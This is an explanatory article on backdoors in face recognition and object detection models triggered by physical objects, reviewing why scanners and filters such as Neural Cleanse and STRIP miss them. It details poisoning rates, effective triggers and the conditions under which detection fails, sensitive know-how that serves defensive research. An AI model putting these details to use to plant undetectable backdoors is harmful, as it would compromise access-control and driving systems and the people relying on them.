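# Why backdoor defenses designed for digital triggers fail on physical ones

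## Backdoors, physical triggers and how a defense is scored

A backdoor is a hidden behavior in a trained machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a trigger, a feature the attacker has chosen in advance. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Research on backdoors in image models goes back to 2017, and the first defenses followed a year later. Most of this work concerns digital triggers, which are patterns the attacker writes into the image file, usually with the same pixels each time. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 defense papers and found that most evaluations use simple, visible patches. A physical trigger is a real object photographed as part of the scene, such as a sticker or a scarf, so its pixels differ from one photograph to the next. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems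 in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) tested four defenses with face accessories as triggers and found that defenses that catch digital triggers often miss physical ones.

Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model nobody has tampered with. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues write that an attacker computes an adversarial alteration for one particular image, and it does not work on others. A backdoor requires tampering with the model first, but the same trigger then works on more or less any image.

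### How poisoned photographs create a backdoor

Suppose a company trains a face recognition model to control a door that only one employee, Alice, may use. The attacker is a contractor who supplies some of the training photographs but never touches the training code. He photographs several colleagues wearing the same pair of sunglasses and labels every picture "Alice". These are the poisoned images, and Alice is the target class, the label he wants the model to give whenever the sunglasses appear.

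Training then adjusts the model's parameters θ to make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ) + Σ ℓ(θ, x′ⱼ, yₜ)

Here ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The left-hand sum covers the clean photographs xᵢ with their correct names yᵢ, and the right-hand sum covers the poisoned photographs x′ⱼ, all with the target label yₜ. The training set now labels the same man with his own name when his face is bare and with Alice's name when he wears the sunglasses. His features alone can't account for both labels, but a model can reduce both sums by using the sunglasses as a cue for "Alice".

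The poisoning rate is the share of all training images that are poisoned. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images on which the model does what the attacker wants. In an experiment by Wenger and colleagues, an attack using sunglasses as the trigger, with a poisoning rate of 25%, had success rates of 94% to 100% on three model designs. Accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at 99% or above, so testing the models only on faces without the sunglasses would not reveal the backdoor.

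### What a camera does to a trigger

A digital trigger has a compact mathematical description, which Wang and colleagues use as the starting point of Neural Cleanse:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The clean image is x and the triggered image is x′. The pattern Δ holds the trigger's colors. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position. Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the original pixel; where it is 0, the original stays; and values in between blend the two. In one face recognition test, the trigger was a white square, 24 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of a photograph 224 pixels wide. Δ is then white, and the mask is 1 at the square's 576 positions, about 1% of the picture, and 0 everywhere else. Neither m nor Δ depends on x, so the attacker can stamp the same square onto any photograph, during training and afterwards.

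For the sunglasses, both symbols need an index k for the individual capture:

x′ₖ = (1 − mₖ)·xₖ + mₖ·Δₖ

When the wearer steps back from the camera, the region where mₖ is above zero shrinks. When he moves sideways it shifts, and when he tilts or turns his head it rotates or narrows. The details inside Δₖ shift and distort along with it. Lighting changes Δₖ, because the lenses are black indoors and full of reflections in the street. Blur changes both by smearing the frame into the surrounding skin, which gives the mask fractional values along the edge and washes detail out of the pattern. A lock of hair across one lens sets part of the mask to zero. In the digital case xₖ is an actual file, but in the physical case no photograph of that moment without the sunglasses exists, so the equation can only describe the picture after it is taken.

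Outdoor scenes add further sources of variation. *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (2023) treats the trigger's size in the image as a function of viewing distance and counts illumination and rain as disturbances. In *Dangerous Cloak* (2022), the trigger is a T-shirt bought at a market, and it also creases and stretches as the wearer moves.

Small differences of this kind can greatly affect whether the model responds to the trigger. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) described a trigger by its location and appearance, and changed each in turn. They trained classifiers on small pictures with a 3-by-3-pixel square in a fixed place. Moving the square by two or three pixels at test time cut the attack success rate from 100% to below 50%. A model trained on only one mask may therefore fail to respond to the trigger under another.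 The attacker with the sunglasses avoids this because his poisoned photographs already vary, so the model learns to respond to a range of masks and patterns.

That range is an obvious possible cause when a defense fails, because a method that searches for one mask and one pattern is looking for something the attacker never used. But the defenses depend in different ways on the trigger staying the same, and some may fail for reasons that have little to do with the camera.

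### Where a defender can step in

A defender can act at three points, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) sorts defenses in much the same way. The company in the example could search its training photographs for poisoned ones, using methods such as spectral signatures and activation clustering. It could examine the finished model before using it, which is called model scanning. Neural Cleanse does this for classifiers, and ODSCAN, MIA and DistScan do it for object detectors. Or it could check each incoming image while the model is running, using STRIP, ShrinkPad or TeCo, or Detector Cleanse for object detectors. When such a method decides whether an image contains a trigger, it is called run-time detection.

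Which of these a defender can use depends mostly on how they got the model. A company that collected its own training photographs can inspect them, but one that bought the model can usually inspect only the model and the incoming images. TrojAI, a program run by the US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, concentrated on finished models for this reason. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues explain in the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that many organizations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training data.

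Other classifications group defenses by when they are applied. *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks* (2025) lists four stages, adding one for changes to the training procedure itself. Abad and colleagues place nearly 60% of the defenses they reviewed after training. This group includes both model scanners, which check a model once, and run-time filters, which check every picture.

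### Object detectors and the attacks on them

The door camera needs a classifier, which gives one label to a whole image. A self-driving car needs an object detector, which outputs a rectangular box, a class such as "person" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object it finds. A box counts as correct if its class is right and it overlaps the true box enough. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and the minimum is often 0.5.

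Object detectors have either one or two stages. A two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, and a second component then classifies each region and adjusts its box. A one-stage detector such as YOLO predicts boxes and class scores directly, at a dense grid of positions. A backdoor scanner that works by comparing the two stages therefore cannot run on YOLO.

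Both designs produce far more boxes than there are objects, often dozens around the same pedestrian. A last step, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping the box with the highest score and deleting others of the same class that overlap it heavily. The user sees only the remaining boxes, but a defender with access to the predictions before this step has many more to analyze.

An attack on a detector can have three effects, and the attacker chooses among them by the way he edits the annotations of his poisoned images. Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *BadDet*, demonstrated all three with triggers that they inserted digitally:

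- For misclassification, the attacker leaves the box where it is and changes its class, so that a car with the trigger on it becomes a "person".
- For disappearance, he deletes the box. The model learns to report nothing where it should report a pedestrian.
- For a phantom object, he adds a box of the target class around the trigger, and the model learns to see a person on an empty stretch of road.

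The T-shirt in *Dangerous Cloak* is a physical case of disappearance: the box around the wearer vanishes.

Attacks also differ in how much of the image they affect. In some, the trigger affects only the object next to it. In one by Chan and colleagues, a single trigger in the top left corner changes the class of every object in the picture. An attack like this, whose trigger disturbs detections across the whole image, is called a scene-level attack. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduce DistScan in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* and test three scene-level attacks: one relabels all objects, one makes them all disappear, and one fills the image with phantom objects. The last has no particular target class, which is a problem for any defense that starts by identifying the target class. For attacks on detectors, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues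 (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, define the attack success rate as the share of triggered images in which the intended misbehavior occurs, whatever it is.

### Detection rates, false positives and the meaning of 50%

The detection rate is the share of bad cases that a defense flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. A "case" can be a model, a training image or an incoming image, so a 40% detection rate for models and a 40% detection rate for images measure different things.

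A detection rate says little without a false positive rate, since a defense that flags every model detects 100% of the backdoored ones. Wang and colleagues tested the scanner MIA for the DistScan paper on pools of 18 backdoored and 18 clean detectors. In one pool, where the attack relabeled all objects, MIA flagged 15 backdoored models (83%) and 12 clean ones, a false positive rate of 67%. In another pool, where the attack made objects disappear, it flagged 14 backdoored models (78%) and no clean ones. The detection rate was lower in the second pool, but every model MIA flagged there was backdoored. In the first pool, MIA was only slightly more likely to flag a backdoored model than a clean one.

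Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two rates. When half of the pool is backdoored and half is clean, it works out as

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

This gives 58% for MIA in the first pool and 89% in the second. A defense that flags nothing has a detection rate and a false positive rate of 0, so it scores 50%. Flagging everything also scores 50%, as does tossing a coin for each model, on average. ODSCAN scored exactly 50% in all twelve settings of the same comparison, and its separate rates show that it called every model clean. Flagging nothing scores 50% only when half the models in the pool are clean. In a pool with 90 clean models and 10 backdoored ones, it scores 90%.

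Most defenses compute a suspicion score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold, so both rates depend on the threshold. Wang and colleagues gave each method the threshold that maximized its accuracy on the same pool used to test it. A high enough threshold flags nothing, so no method's accuracy could fall below 50%, however bad its suspicion scores were.

AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly picked bad case gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly picked clean one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. For the attack that floods the scene with phantoms, MIA's AUROC was 0.00. Almost every clean model looked more suspicious than every backdoored one, which MIA's 50% accuracy did not show. In the pool where MIA reached 58% accuracy, its AUROC was 0.40, so it beat chance there only because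 the threshold was picked afterwards.

TrojAI also ended up with AUROC as its main measure. At first it scored teams by cross entropy, which heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their effort adjusting their stated probabilities, even though their yes-or-no verdicts were already fairly good.

Whoever deploys a defense still has to set a threshold, usually without any known backdoors to tune it on. A common method is to fix the false positive rate on clean data and accept the resulting detection rate. Wenger and colleagues set STRIP's false positive rate to 5% this way. Whether 5% is tolerable depends on how rare triggers are. If the door camera takes 10,000 pictures a day and one shows the attacker in his sunglasses, a filter with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate will probably stop him, but it will also block about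 500 innocent pictures. Published evaluations often leave out these false positives. Abad and colleagues found that most defense papers do not discuss what happens when someone applies the defense to a model that has no backdoor.

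## The face-accessory experiment that tested four defenses

The claim that backdoor defenses fail on physical triggers comes mainly from an experiment that Wenger and colleagues presented in 2021 at CVPR, a computer vision conference. They knew of no public dataset that showed the same object on many different people, so they took their own photographs. They used these to train backdoored face recognition models, then tested four published defenses on the models.

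### Ten people and seven objects

Ten volunteers posed indoors and outdoors for a phone camera, with and without seven objects: colored dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary face tattoos (one outlined, one filled in), a piece of white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 were clean and 2,670 showed a trigger, or about 380 for each object.

A few hundred clean photographs are too few to train a face recognition model from scratch, so Wenger and colleagues started with three networks, VGG16, ResNet50 and DenseNet, that they had already trained on large public collections of faces. They replaced the last layer with a new one for the ten volunteers and retrained only the last two layers. They enlarged the training set with flipped, rotated and shifted copies of the photographs. Without a backdoor, the models recognized 99% to 100% of the clean test photographs.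 Because the earlier layers didn't change, any backdoor had to rely on visual features that the network had already learned from other people's faces.

Wenger and colleagues used four fifths of the clean photographs, about 428, for training. A poisoning rate of 25% then required roughly 143 photographs of people wearing the trigger, all labeled with the target's name. These outnumbered the genuine photographs in the target class by about three to one, which matters for defenses that search the training data. The researchers measured the attack success rate on the remaining photographs of the same object. They repeated the procedure with each of the ten volunteers as the target and averaged the results.

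### Which objects worked

The table below shows the attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 25%. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy on clean photographs across the three designs.

| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90–98% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99–100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90–99% |
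| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 90–99% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% | 94–98% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% | 94–100% |
| Earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% | 63–92% |

Wenger and colleagues report that every object except the earrings succeeded more than 90% of the time, but the white tape did not on DenseNet. On VGG16, the success rates of the six working objects leveled off at 98% or more as the poisoning rate rose. They say an attacker needs a poisoning rate of 15% to 25%.

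Earrings worked poorly as a trigger even when the attacker poisoned much more data. At a poisoning rate of 40%, the attack on VGG16 succeeded only 80% of the time, and accuracy on clean photographs had fallen to 75%. Size doesn't explain this, since the tattoos are about as small. Wenger and colleagues first used class activation maps, which mark the regions of an image that contribute most to a model's answer. Those regions were mostly on the face, whether or not the person wore earrings. They then used image editing software to move the earring and trained new models for each position. The farther the earring was from the center of the face, the less often the attack worked. On VGG16, earrings placed on the face succeeded 99% of the time. Moving a bandana off the face lowered its success rate from 98% to 72%, and moving sunglasses off the face lowered theirs from 99% to 81%.

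The DenseNet results are less clear-cut than the paper's text suggests. Sunglasses placed off the face still produced the target label in every test photograph, and the bandana did so in 95%, but accuracy on clean photographs fell to 82% and 64%, respectively. An earring backdoor tends to make the model misclassify clean faces as the target, probably because training has tied the target label to the volunteers' own features instead of the earring. A model that predicts the target too often will also have a high attack success rate, so the DenseNet figures are weak evidence that triggers work away from the face.

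This restricts an attacker only mildly, because many objects can be worn on the face. But it means the six objects left for the defense tests are all in the part of the image the model already relies on.

### Weaker attackers and worse pictures

The attack's success rate stayed high when the test photographs were blurred, heavily compressed or noisy, especially with the bandana and the sunglasses. In some cases it stayed high even after accuracy on clean faces had dropped noticeably. With some of the other objects, the success rate and the accuracy fell together gradually as image quality worsened.

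In another test, the attacker controlled only part of the data. Wenger and colleagues combined photographs of their ten volunteers with those of 65 public figures from an existing dataset. They poisoned a quarter of the volunteers' photographs and chose one of the public figures as the target, so the attacker had photographs of only the volunteers wearing the trigger. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still succeeded at least 97% of the time, the dots 85% and the white tape 68%.

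An attacker may not need to photograph anyone wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues cut the sunglasses and the bandana out of a picture, pasted them onto clean faces and trained a model on the edited images. People wearing the real objects then set off the backdoor about as reliably as the pasted versions did.

The researchers also tested objects instead of faces, using a smiley sticker as the trigger on items such as mugs, backpacks and laptops. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time once the poisoning rate reached 10%. But all the clean pictures came from ImageNet, a public image collection, while the researchers took all the pictures with stickers in their own surroundings. A model could have learned to recognize those rooms or that camera instead of the sticker, and the attack would still have appeared to succeed. The evidence from faces is better because the same volunteers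 posed with and without each accessory in a range of settings.

### How the study chose and scored the defenses

Wenger and colleagues looked for defenses that took different approaches and had code published by their inventors, to keep modifications to a minimum. They found seven candidates and dropped three. The available version of ABS, which scans a model by stimulating its neurons, ran only on models for CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. NIC, which checks a network's internal behavior, had no public code. Fine-Pruning needs photographs that the defender knows are clean, which they considered incompatible with an attacker who can poison the training data. However, STRIP, which they kept, also needs clean images to blend with the suspect one.

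The four remaining defenses were Neural Cleanse, spectral signatures, activation clustering and STRIP, all of which had previously been tested only on digital triggers. The study tested them on models with a poisoning rate of 25%, using each of the six objects other than the earrings as a trigger. Neural Cleanse's detection rate is the share of backdoored models it flagged. For spectral signatures and activation clustering, it is the share of poisoned training images they found, and for STRIP, it is the share of triggered images it caught at run time. No defense had a detection rate above 60% for any object, though the rates for models and images are not directly comparable.

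An earlier version of the paper included a test of Fine-Pruning, which removes a backdoor without first detecting it. It deletes the neurons that clean images hardly use, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them. Wenger and colleagues could delete up to 95% of the neurons before the models stopped recognizing clean faces, and at that point the attack still worked up to half the time for some objects. Deleting enough neurons to stop the attack entirely also reduced clean accuracy to zero. They contrasted this with a published result for a digital trigger, where deleting 70% of the neurons had disabled the backdoor and reduced clean accuracy by only 4%. That result came from someone else's face recognition model, so the two cases differed in more than the trigger.

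### Other accessories that set off the bandana backdoor

Wenger and colleagues also tested the bandana backdoor with 26 other ordinary accessories, and more than half of them triggered it over half the time. The model had evidently learned something broader than the bandana in the poisoned photographs.

This could give the attack away. If the door's log keeps listing colleagues in scarves and hats as Alice, someone may investigate. They may also blame the errors on the covered faces, which are hard to recognize anyway. The errors are suspicious because they all give the same name, but an operator would have to look at them together to notice.

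An obvious way for the attacker to make such accidents rarer is to add training photographs of people in other accessories, labeled with their correct names, so that training penalizes a response to anything except the bandana. Wenger and colleagues report that an attacker can largely reduce the problem, but they give no figure in the text for how much of it remains.

A defender could also provoke the accidents on purpose before putting the model to use. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) describes a model scanner based on this idea. For a given label, the scanner first uses optimization to reconstruct a pattern that makes the model give that label, a step called trigger inversion. The pattern usually doesn't look like anything a person could wear, so the scanner takes 50 pictures of hats, sunglasses, masks, bow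 ties and fake moustaches, finds the position and size at which each one best matches the pattern, and pastes it there on clean faces. The accessory's fooling rate is the share of these faces that the model then assigns to the label.

They tested this on 50 backdoored models, each with a different accessory as its trigger. The scanner's collection held similar items but never the same one, for example a different design of red sunglasses. The best candidate had a fooling rate above 80% for 92% of the models, so look-alikes generally worked. For 74% of the models, the top five candidates included an item of the right type and color. That figure was 56% when they pasted every accessory at many positions and sizes without using the reconstructed pattern as a guide.

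Those tests assume that the defender knows the model has a backdoor and which label is the target. Without that knowledge, the scanner has to try every label and decide whether any fooling rate is suspiciously high. On ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the AUROC was 0.817. With the threshold at a fooling rate of 80%, the false positive rate was 50%, meaning that half the clean networks identified most faces as one particular person when some accessory was added. Raj and colleagues interpret these cases as backdoors that arose by accident. They may be right, but a company can't use this scan to distinguish accidental backdoors from ones that somebody planted. The paper also reports a detection rate of 94%, which can't be a share of ten networks, so it must count or average something else.

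An attacker can make the search harder by requiring two objects at once, such as a red hat and a blue bow tie. In ten such models, unguided pasting never identified the pair, but the guided search still found a working combination for eight of them. Both the attacker and the scanner pasted in all their accessories, so these experiments don't show whether a pasted look-alike would reveal a backdoor trained on real photographs. The 26 accessories suggest that such backdoors can be broad enough for this to work.

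### Small numbers and a missing control

The evidence on the defenses is limited. Ten volunteers give ten possible targets, so Neural Cleanse's detection rate for each object appears to come from ten models. A single model would then change the rate by ten percentage points. The models are also not independent, because they share the same faces and most of the same photographs. The results table gives no false positive rates.

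A poisoning rate of 25% also favors the attacker, because a contractor who supplies a few hundred pictures to a large dataset controls a much smaller share of it. The test with 65 additional public figures is closer to that situation, but the published defense results don't cover it. In the earlier version of the paper, Wenger and colleagues warned that findings on faces might not apply to other kinds of images. They also said that the pandemic and the work of taking photographs had limited the conditions they could include.

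*Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) identifies the shortage of real photographs as the main obstacle to research on physical backdoors. It proposes searching collections such as ImageNet for objects that already appear alongside many different classes and relabeling those pictures as poison. It also states that physical triggers "resist all defenses targeting digital trigger backdoors", but a test of four defenses on ten faces cannot support a claim that broad.

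The largest gap in the experiment is that the table of defense results lists only the six physical objects, with no digital trigger for comparison. Wenger and colleagues also trained models on the same three network designs with a digital square as the trigger, and the attack succeeded 91% of the time on VGG16, 98% on DenseNet and 100% on ResNet50. The evidence that the defenses work on digital triggers comes from earlier papers, which used other models and other data.

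So the low detection rates could have causes other than the camera. The small dataset, the frozen layers, the high poisoning rate or the default settings of the published code might have made the same defenses fail on a plain white square too. Running the square through the same code would have tested this. The models trained on pasted sunglasses would have allowed a closer comparison, since the same object was also tested as a worn trigger. The results also differ a good deal between objects. Neural Cleanse flagged six of the ten models with dot stickers and none of those with the bandana, although both triggers were real objects photographed with the same phone.

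## Neural Cleanse: searching a model for a small hidden pattern

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues presented in 2019, scans a finished model for a backdoor. The defender needs the model and some correctly labeled clean images, but no example of the trigger. For each class, the method uses optimization to search for the smallest pattern that makes the model assign every image to that class. In the door camera example, making the model label every face "Bob" might require changing many pixels. If the model has a backdoor for "Alice", changing a small patch may be enough to make it label every face "Alice". Neural Cleanse treats an unusually small pattern as the sign of a backdoor.

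### The search for a mask and a pattern

The search assumes that the trigger has the form of a digital one, with a single mask m and a single pattern Δ for all images. For a class y, the program minimizes

Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y) + λ·|m|

The sum runs over the clean images x, f is the model, and ℓ measures its error, as in training. The size of the mask, |m|, is the sum of its values over all pixel positions, which is 576 for the 24-by-24-pixel white square. The weight λ sets the penalty for a large mask.

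At each step, the program calculates how a slight change to each mask value and color would affect the total, then adjusts them all to lower it. This is possible because the mask can hold fractions, so a pixel can fade out of the pattern gradually. Meanwhile, the program keeps adjusting λ so that more than 99% of the clean images still get the label y. In effect, it shrinks the mask as far as that condition allows. It then repeats the search for the next class, so a model that recognizes ten people needs ten searches.

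With a digital trigger, the attacker's own mask and pattern solve the search problem, or nearly do, so the smallest mask for the target class can't be much larger than the trigger. This limit doesn't apply to the other classes. Often the search finds something even smaller than the trigger. In the face recognition test, the trigger was a 24-pixel square with a size of 576, and the reconstructed mask had a size of only 171. In another model, whose attackers had tuned the trigger to particular neurons, a square of size 3,481 shrank to 311 and appeared in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues explain that the model may not have learned the trigger's exact shape and color, and that the size penalty removes pixels the backdoor doesn't need. Neural Cleanse can therefore detect a backdoor without recovering the real trigger, as long as some small pattern activates it.

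A photographed trigger appears in the poisoned photographs as many different masks and patterns. Perhaps none of them, pasted at the same place on every clean face, would produce the target label 99% of the time. The search would then have to enlarge the mask until it reached that rate, and the target class's mask might end up as large as those of the other classes.

### Comparing the masks

Once every class has a mask size L, Neural Cleanse checks whether any of them is abnormally small. It measures the spread of the sizes by their median absolute deviation, or MAD:

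MAD = median of |Lᵢ − median(L)|

score of class k = |Lₖ − median(L)| / (1.4826 · MAD)

Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD hardly changes when one value is extreme, so a tiny mask doesn't inflate the spread and lower its own score. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. It classifies the model as backdoored if it flags at least one class.

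Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has ten classes. The target class has a mask of size 52, and the others have sizes of 95, 98, 100, 101, 103, 104, 106, 108 and 110. The median is 102. The sorted distances from it are 1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 7, 8 and 50, so the MAD is 4. The target class scores 50 / (1.4826 · 4), or about 8.4, and Neural Cleanse flags it.

Now suppose the target's mask has a size of 94. The median and the MAD stay the same, and the score falls to 8 / 5.93, or about 1.3. The target still has the smallest mask of the ten, but Neural Cleanse classifies the model as clean. With these numbers, it misses any target mask larger than about 90.

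The threshold of 2 also produces false alarms. If the sizes in a clean model were independent and followed a normal distribution, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the median. With ten classes, at least one would do so in about 21% of clean models.

### How well it works on pasted patches

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models that recognized digits, traffic signs or faces. All six scored above 3, and the clean versions all scored below 2. The verdicts stayed the same when they replaced the white square with one made of randomly colored pixels.

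One of these models resembles those in the face-accessory experiment. The researchers built it to recognize 65 public figures by retraining only the last four layers of a face recognition network. Neural Cleanse found the white square in this model, so the method can work when most layers are frozen. But this was a single model with 65 classes, and the models with physical triggers had only ten.

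*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test on models from the TrojAI program. These models classify artificial traffic signs pasted onto street photographs, and the triggers were solid-colored polygons. Neural Cleanse flagged 85 of the 92 backdoored models (92%), but also 85 of the 552 clean ones (15%).

Some false alarms arise because two classes look alike. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean TrojAI model whose classes include two similar signs. A small pattern resembling one sign's central symbol changed the label when pasted onto the other sign, and Neural Cleanse reported this as a backdoor.

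Wang and colleagues also tested how large a trigger their method could detect. They enlarged the white square on traffic signs and found that the target's mask no longer stood out once the square was more than 14 pixels wide in an image 32 pixels wide, or 19% of the picture. The limit was 18% for digits and 39% for a model that recognized 1,283 people. They attribute the difference to the number of classes. When a model has more classes, turning every image into a given class takes a larger change, so a larger trigger still looks small by comparison.

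The comparison also assumes that most classes are clean. When more than 8 of the 43 traffic signs had their own backdoor, the small masks were no longer unusual enough to flag reliably. Detecting a backdoor that affects images of only one class requires a separate search for every pair of classes, which the standard version of Neural Cleanse doesn't do. On an equal mix of clean models and models with such backdoors, Cheng and colleagues measured its accuracy at 53%, close to guessing.

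### The results on face accessories

Wenger and colleagues used the same threshold of 2. The table shows the share of backdoored models that Neural Cleanse flagged for each object. The other two columns give the correlation between activations for faces with the object and activations for clean faces. Activations are the values a network's neurons compute for an image. A correlation of 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

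| Trigger | Models flagged | Correlation, last convolutional layer | Correlation, last fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| White tape | 30% | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Bandana | 0% | 0.67 | 0.48 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 10 of the 60 backdoored face models (ten per object), or 17%, barely more than the 15% of clean TrojAI models it flagged. The two sets of models differ too much for a strict comparison, but without a false positive rate for clean face models, we can't tell whether the trigger caused all 10 detections.

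Wenger and colleagues say that the scores for the bandana, the sunglasses and both tattoos often fell well below the threshold of 2, so lowering it slightly wouldn't have caught most of the missed backdoors.

The difference in detections between tape and tattoos could be due to chance. If the two were equally easy to detect, a split of three to zero between two groups of ten would still occur about one time in five. The gap between the dots and the objects with no detections is much harder to attribute to chance.

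### Is size the reason?

Wang and colleagues had already shown that Neural Cleanse misses a digital square if it is large enough, so size could also explain why it misses physical triggers. The bandana results are consistent with this explanation. Wenger and colleagues describe the bandana and the sunglasses as the two bigger objects, and Neural Cleanse caught only one of the 20 models that used them. These models also had only ten classes, the same number as the digit model, for which the largest detectable square covered 18% of the picture.

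Trigger size can't fully explain which backdoors Neural Cleanse misses. The tattoos are about the size of the earrings, yet Neural Cleanse missed all 20 models with tattoo triggers. If size decided the outcome, it should have caught the tattoos more often than the sunglasses. Size may still help to hide the bandana.

An object's size is also only a rough guide to the size of its mask, as the square that shrank from 3,481 to 311 shows. The score depends on how the smallest pattern that works for the target compares with those for the other nine people. Wenger and colleagues don't report the mask sizes behind the scores, so a low score could mean that the target's mask was large, that the other masks were small, or that the sizes varied so much that none stood out.

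### Is it because the trigger looks different in every photograph?

This explanation concerns Neural Cleanse's central assumption, that one mask and one pattern describe the trigger. It could account for the low rates overall, because all six triggers were real objects that varied from picture to picture. Without measurements of how much each object varied, it doesn't explain the ranking. Dots and tattoos both lie flat on the skin and move with the face, yet the rate is 60% for dots and 0% for tattoos. The rotated and shifted copies that Wenger and colleagues added to the training set don't explain the gap either, because they added them in the same way for every trigger.

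Neural Cleanse can sometimes find a trigger that varies. Wang and colleagues trained a traffic sign model with nine white squares, in the corners, along the edges and in the center, each of which produced the same target label on its own. Neural Cleanse found one of them on the first run. The search needs only one pattern that works, so having several could even make it easier. But each square always had the same pixels in the same place. A model trained on photographs may learn a general feature, such as "something is covering this part of the face", that no small fixed pattern can imitate.

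If so, Neural Cleanse should do better when the model has learned something narrow, as it did with the sunglasses. More than half of the other accessories tested could readily set off the bandana backdoor, but only one of 15 new pairs of sunglasses set off the sunglasses backdoor. Wenger and colleagues attribute this to three volunteers who wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which taught the model not to treat all eyewear as the trigger. When they left those volunteers out of the training data, all 15 pairs set off the backdoor every time. Neural Cleanse caught only one of the ten models with the narrow sunglasses backdoor, compared with none for the bandana. That is no real improvement, but the sunglasses are also large, which may have hidden any benefit of the narrower backdoor.

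A researcher could test whether a suitable pattern exists by cutting a tattoo out of one photograph, pasting it at a fixed position on clean faces and running the edited images through the models that Neural Cleanse missed. If the models gave nearly all the faces the target label, a small mask would exist, so either the optimization failed to find it or the masks for the other people's labels were just as small. If they didn't, the variation between photographs would be a much stronger candidate explanation for the misses. The published detection rates are compatible with either result.

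### Is it because the trigger resembles ordinary facial features?

Wenger and colleagues suggest that networks may already represent real objects much like features of clean images. They offer this to explain why activation clustering, another defense, fails, but it could apply to Neural Cleanse too. A trigger that resembled normal facial features might give the target class a mask no smaller than those of other classes.

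If this were the main cause, the objects with the highest correlations should be the hardest to detect. The table shows no such pattern. In the convolutional layer, the dots and the tape have the two highest correlations, and Neural Cleanse caught them most often. The sunglasses and the bandana have the lowest, and Neural Cleanse almost always missed them.

These correlations are imperfect evidence. According to the table's caption, they all come from a model with a sunglasses backdoor. If so, that model had never learned the other five objects as triggers. Correlation over a whole layer could also miss a strong response in a few neurons.

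Faces could also interfere because small changes around the eyes or mouth may be enough to make the model recognize a different person. The clean classes might then have small masks too, and the backdoor's mask would not stand out. This doesn't always happen, since Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in the model of 65 public figures. However, the trigger in that model was a white square in a corner, away from the face, while all six accessories were on the face. Testing a white square pasted onto the middle of the face would separate the effect of the trigger's location from the effect of photographing it.

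None of the three explanations accounts for all six detection rates. The tattoos rule out size as the only cause, and the correlations don't support overlap with facial features as a cause. Variation between photographs remains a plausible explanation, but nobody has measured it for these objects or isolated its effect on the search.

### Warped and filtered images

Neural Cleanse also fails on some triggers that never pass through a camera. An attack called WaNet warps the image smoothly and too slightly for most people to notice. Other attacks apply an Instagram-style photo filter. For each attack, Cheng and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored models and 20 clean ones. Its accuracy was 88% for pasted patches, 65% for warping, and 55% and 45% for two filters.

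Neural Cleanse's equation describes a single pattern pasted onto every image, which cannot reproduce a warp or a filter. A warp moves the pixels already in the image, so it changes a picture of a cat differently from a picture of a truck. A filter likewise computes each new color from the old one. For warping, Cheng and colleagues found that the search instead produced a very large pattern, much like pasting a picture of the target class over the original. A pattern that large works for any class, with or without a backdoor, so it gives no reason for suspicion.

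This shows that a trigger whose pixels vary can defeat Neural Cleanse without any change in pose or lighting. But warps and filters also alter the whole picture, so these tests don't separate the effect of variation from the effect of size. The tattoos are more informative because they vary without being large.

### What later inversion methods changed

Several later scanners also reconstruct a trigger but change how they search for it, mostly to make the search faster or to catch other kinds of digital trigger.

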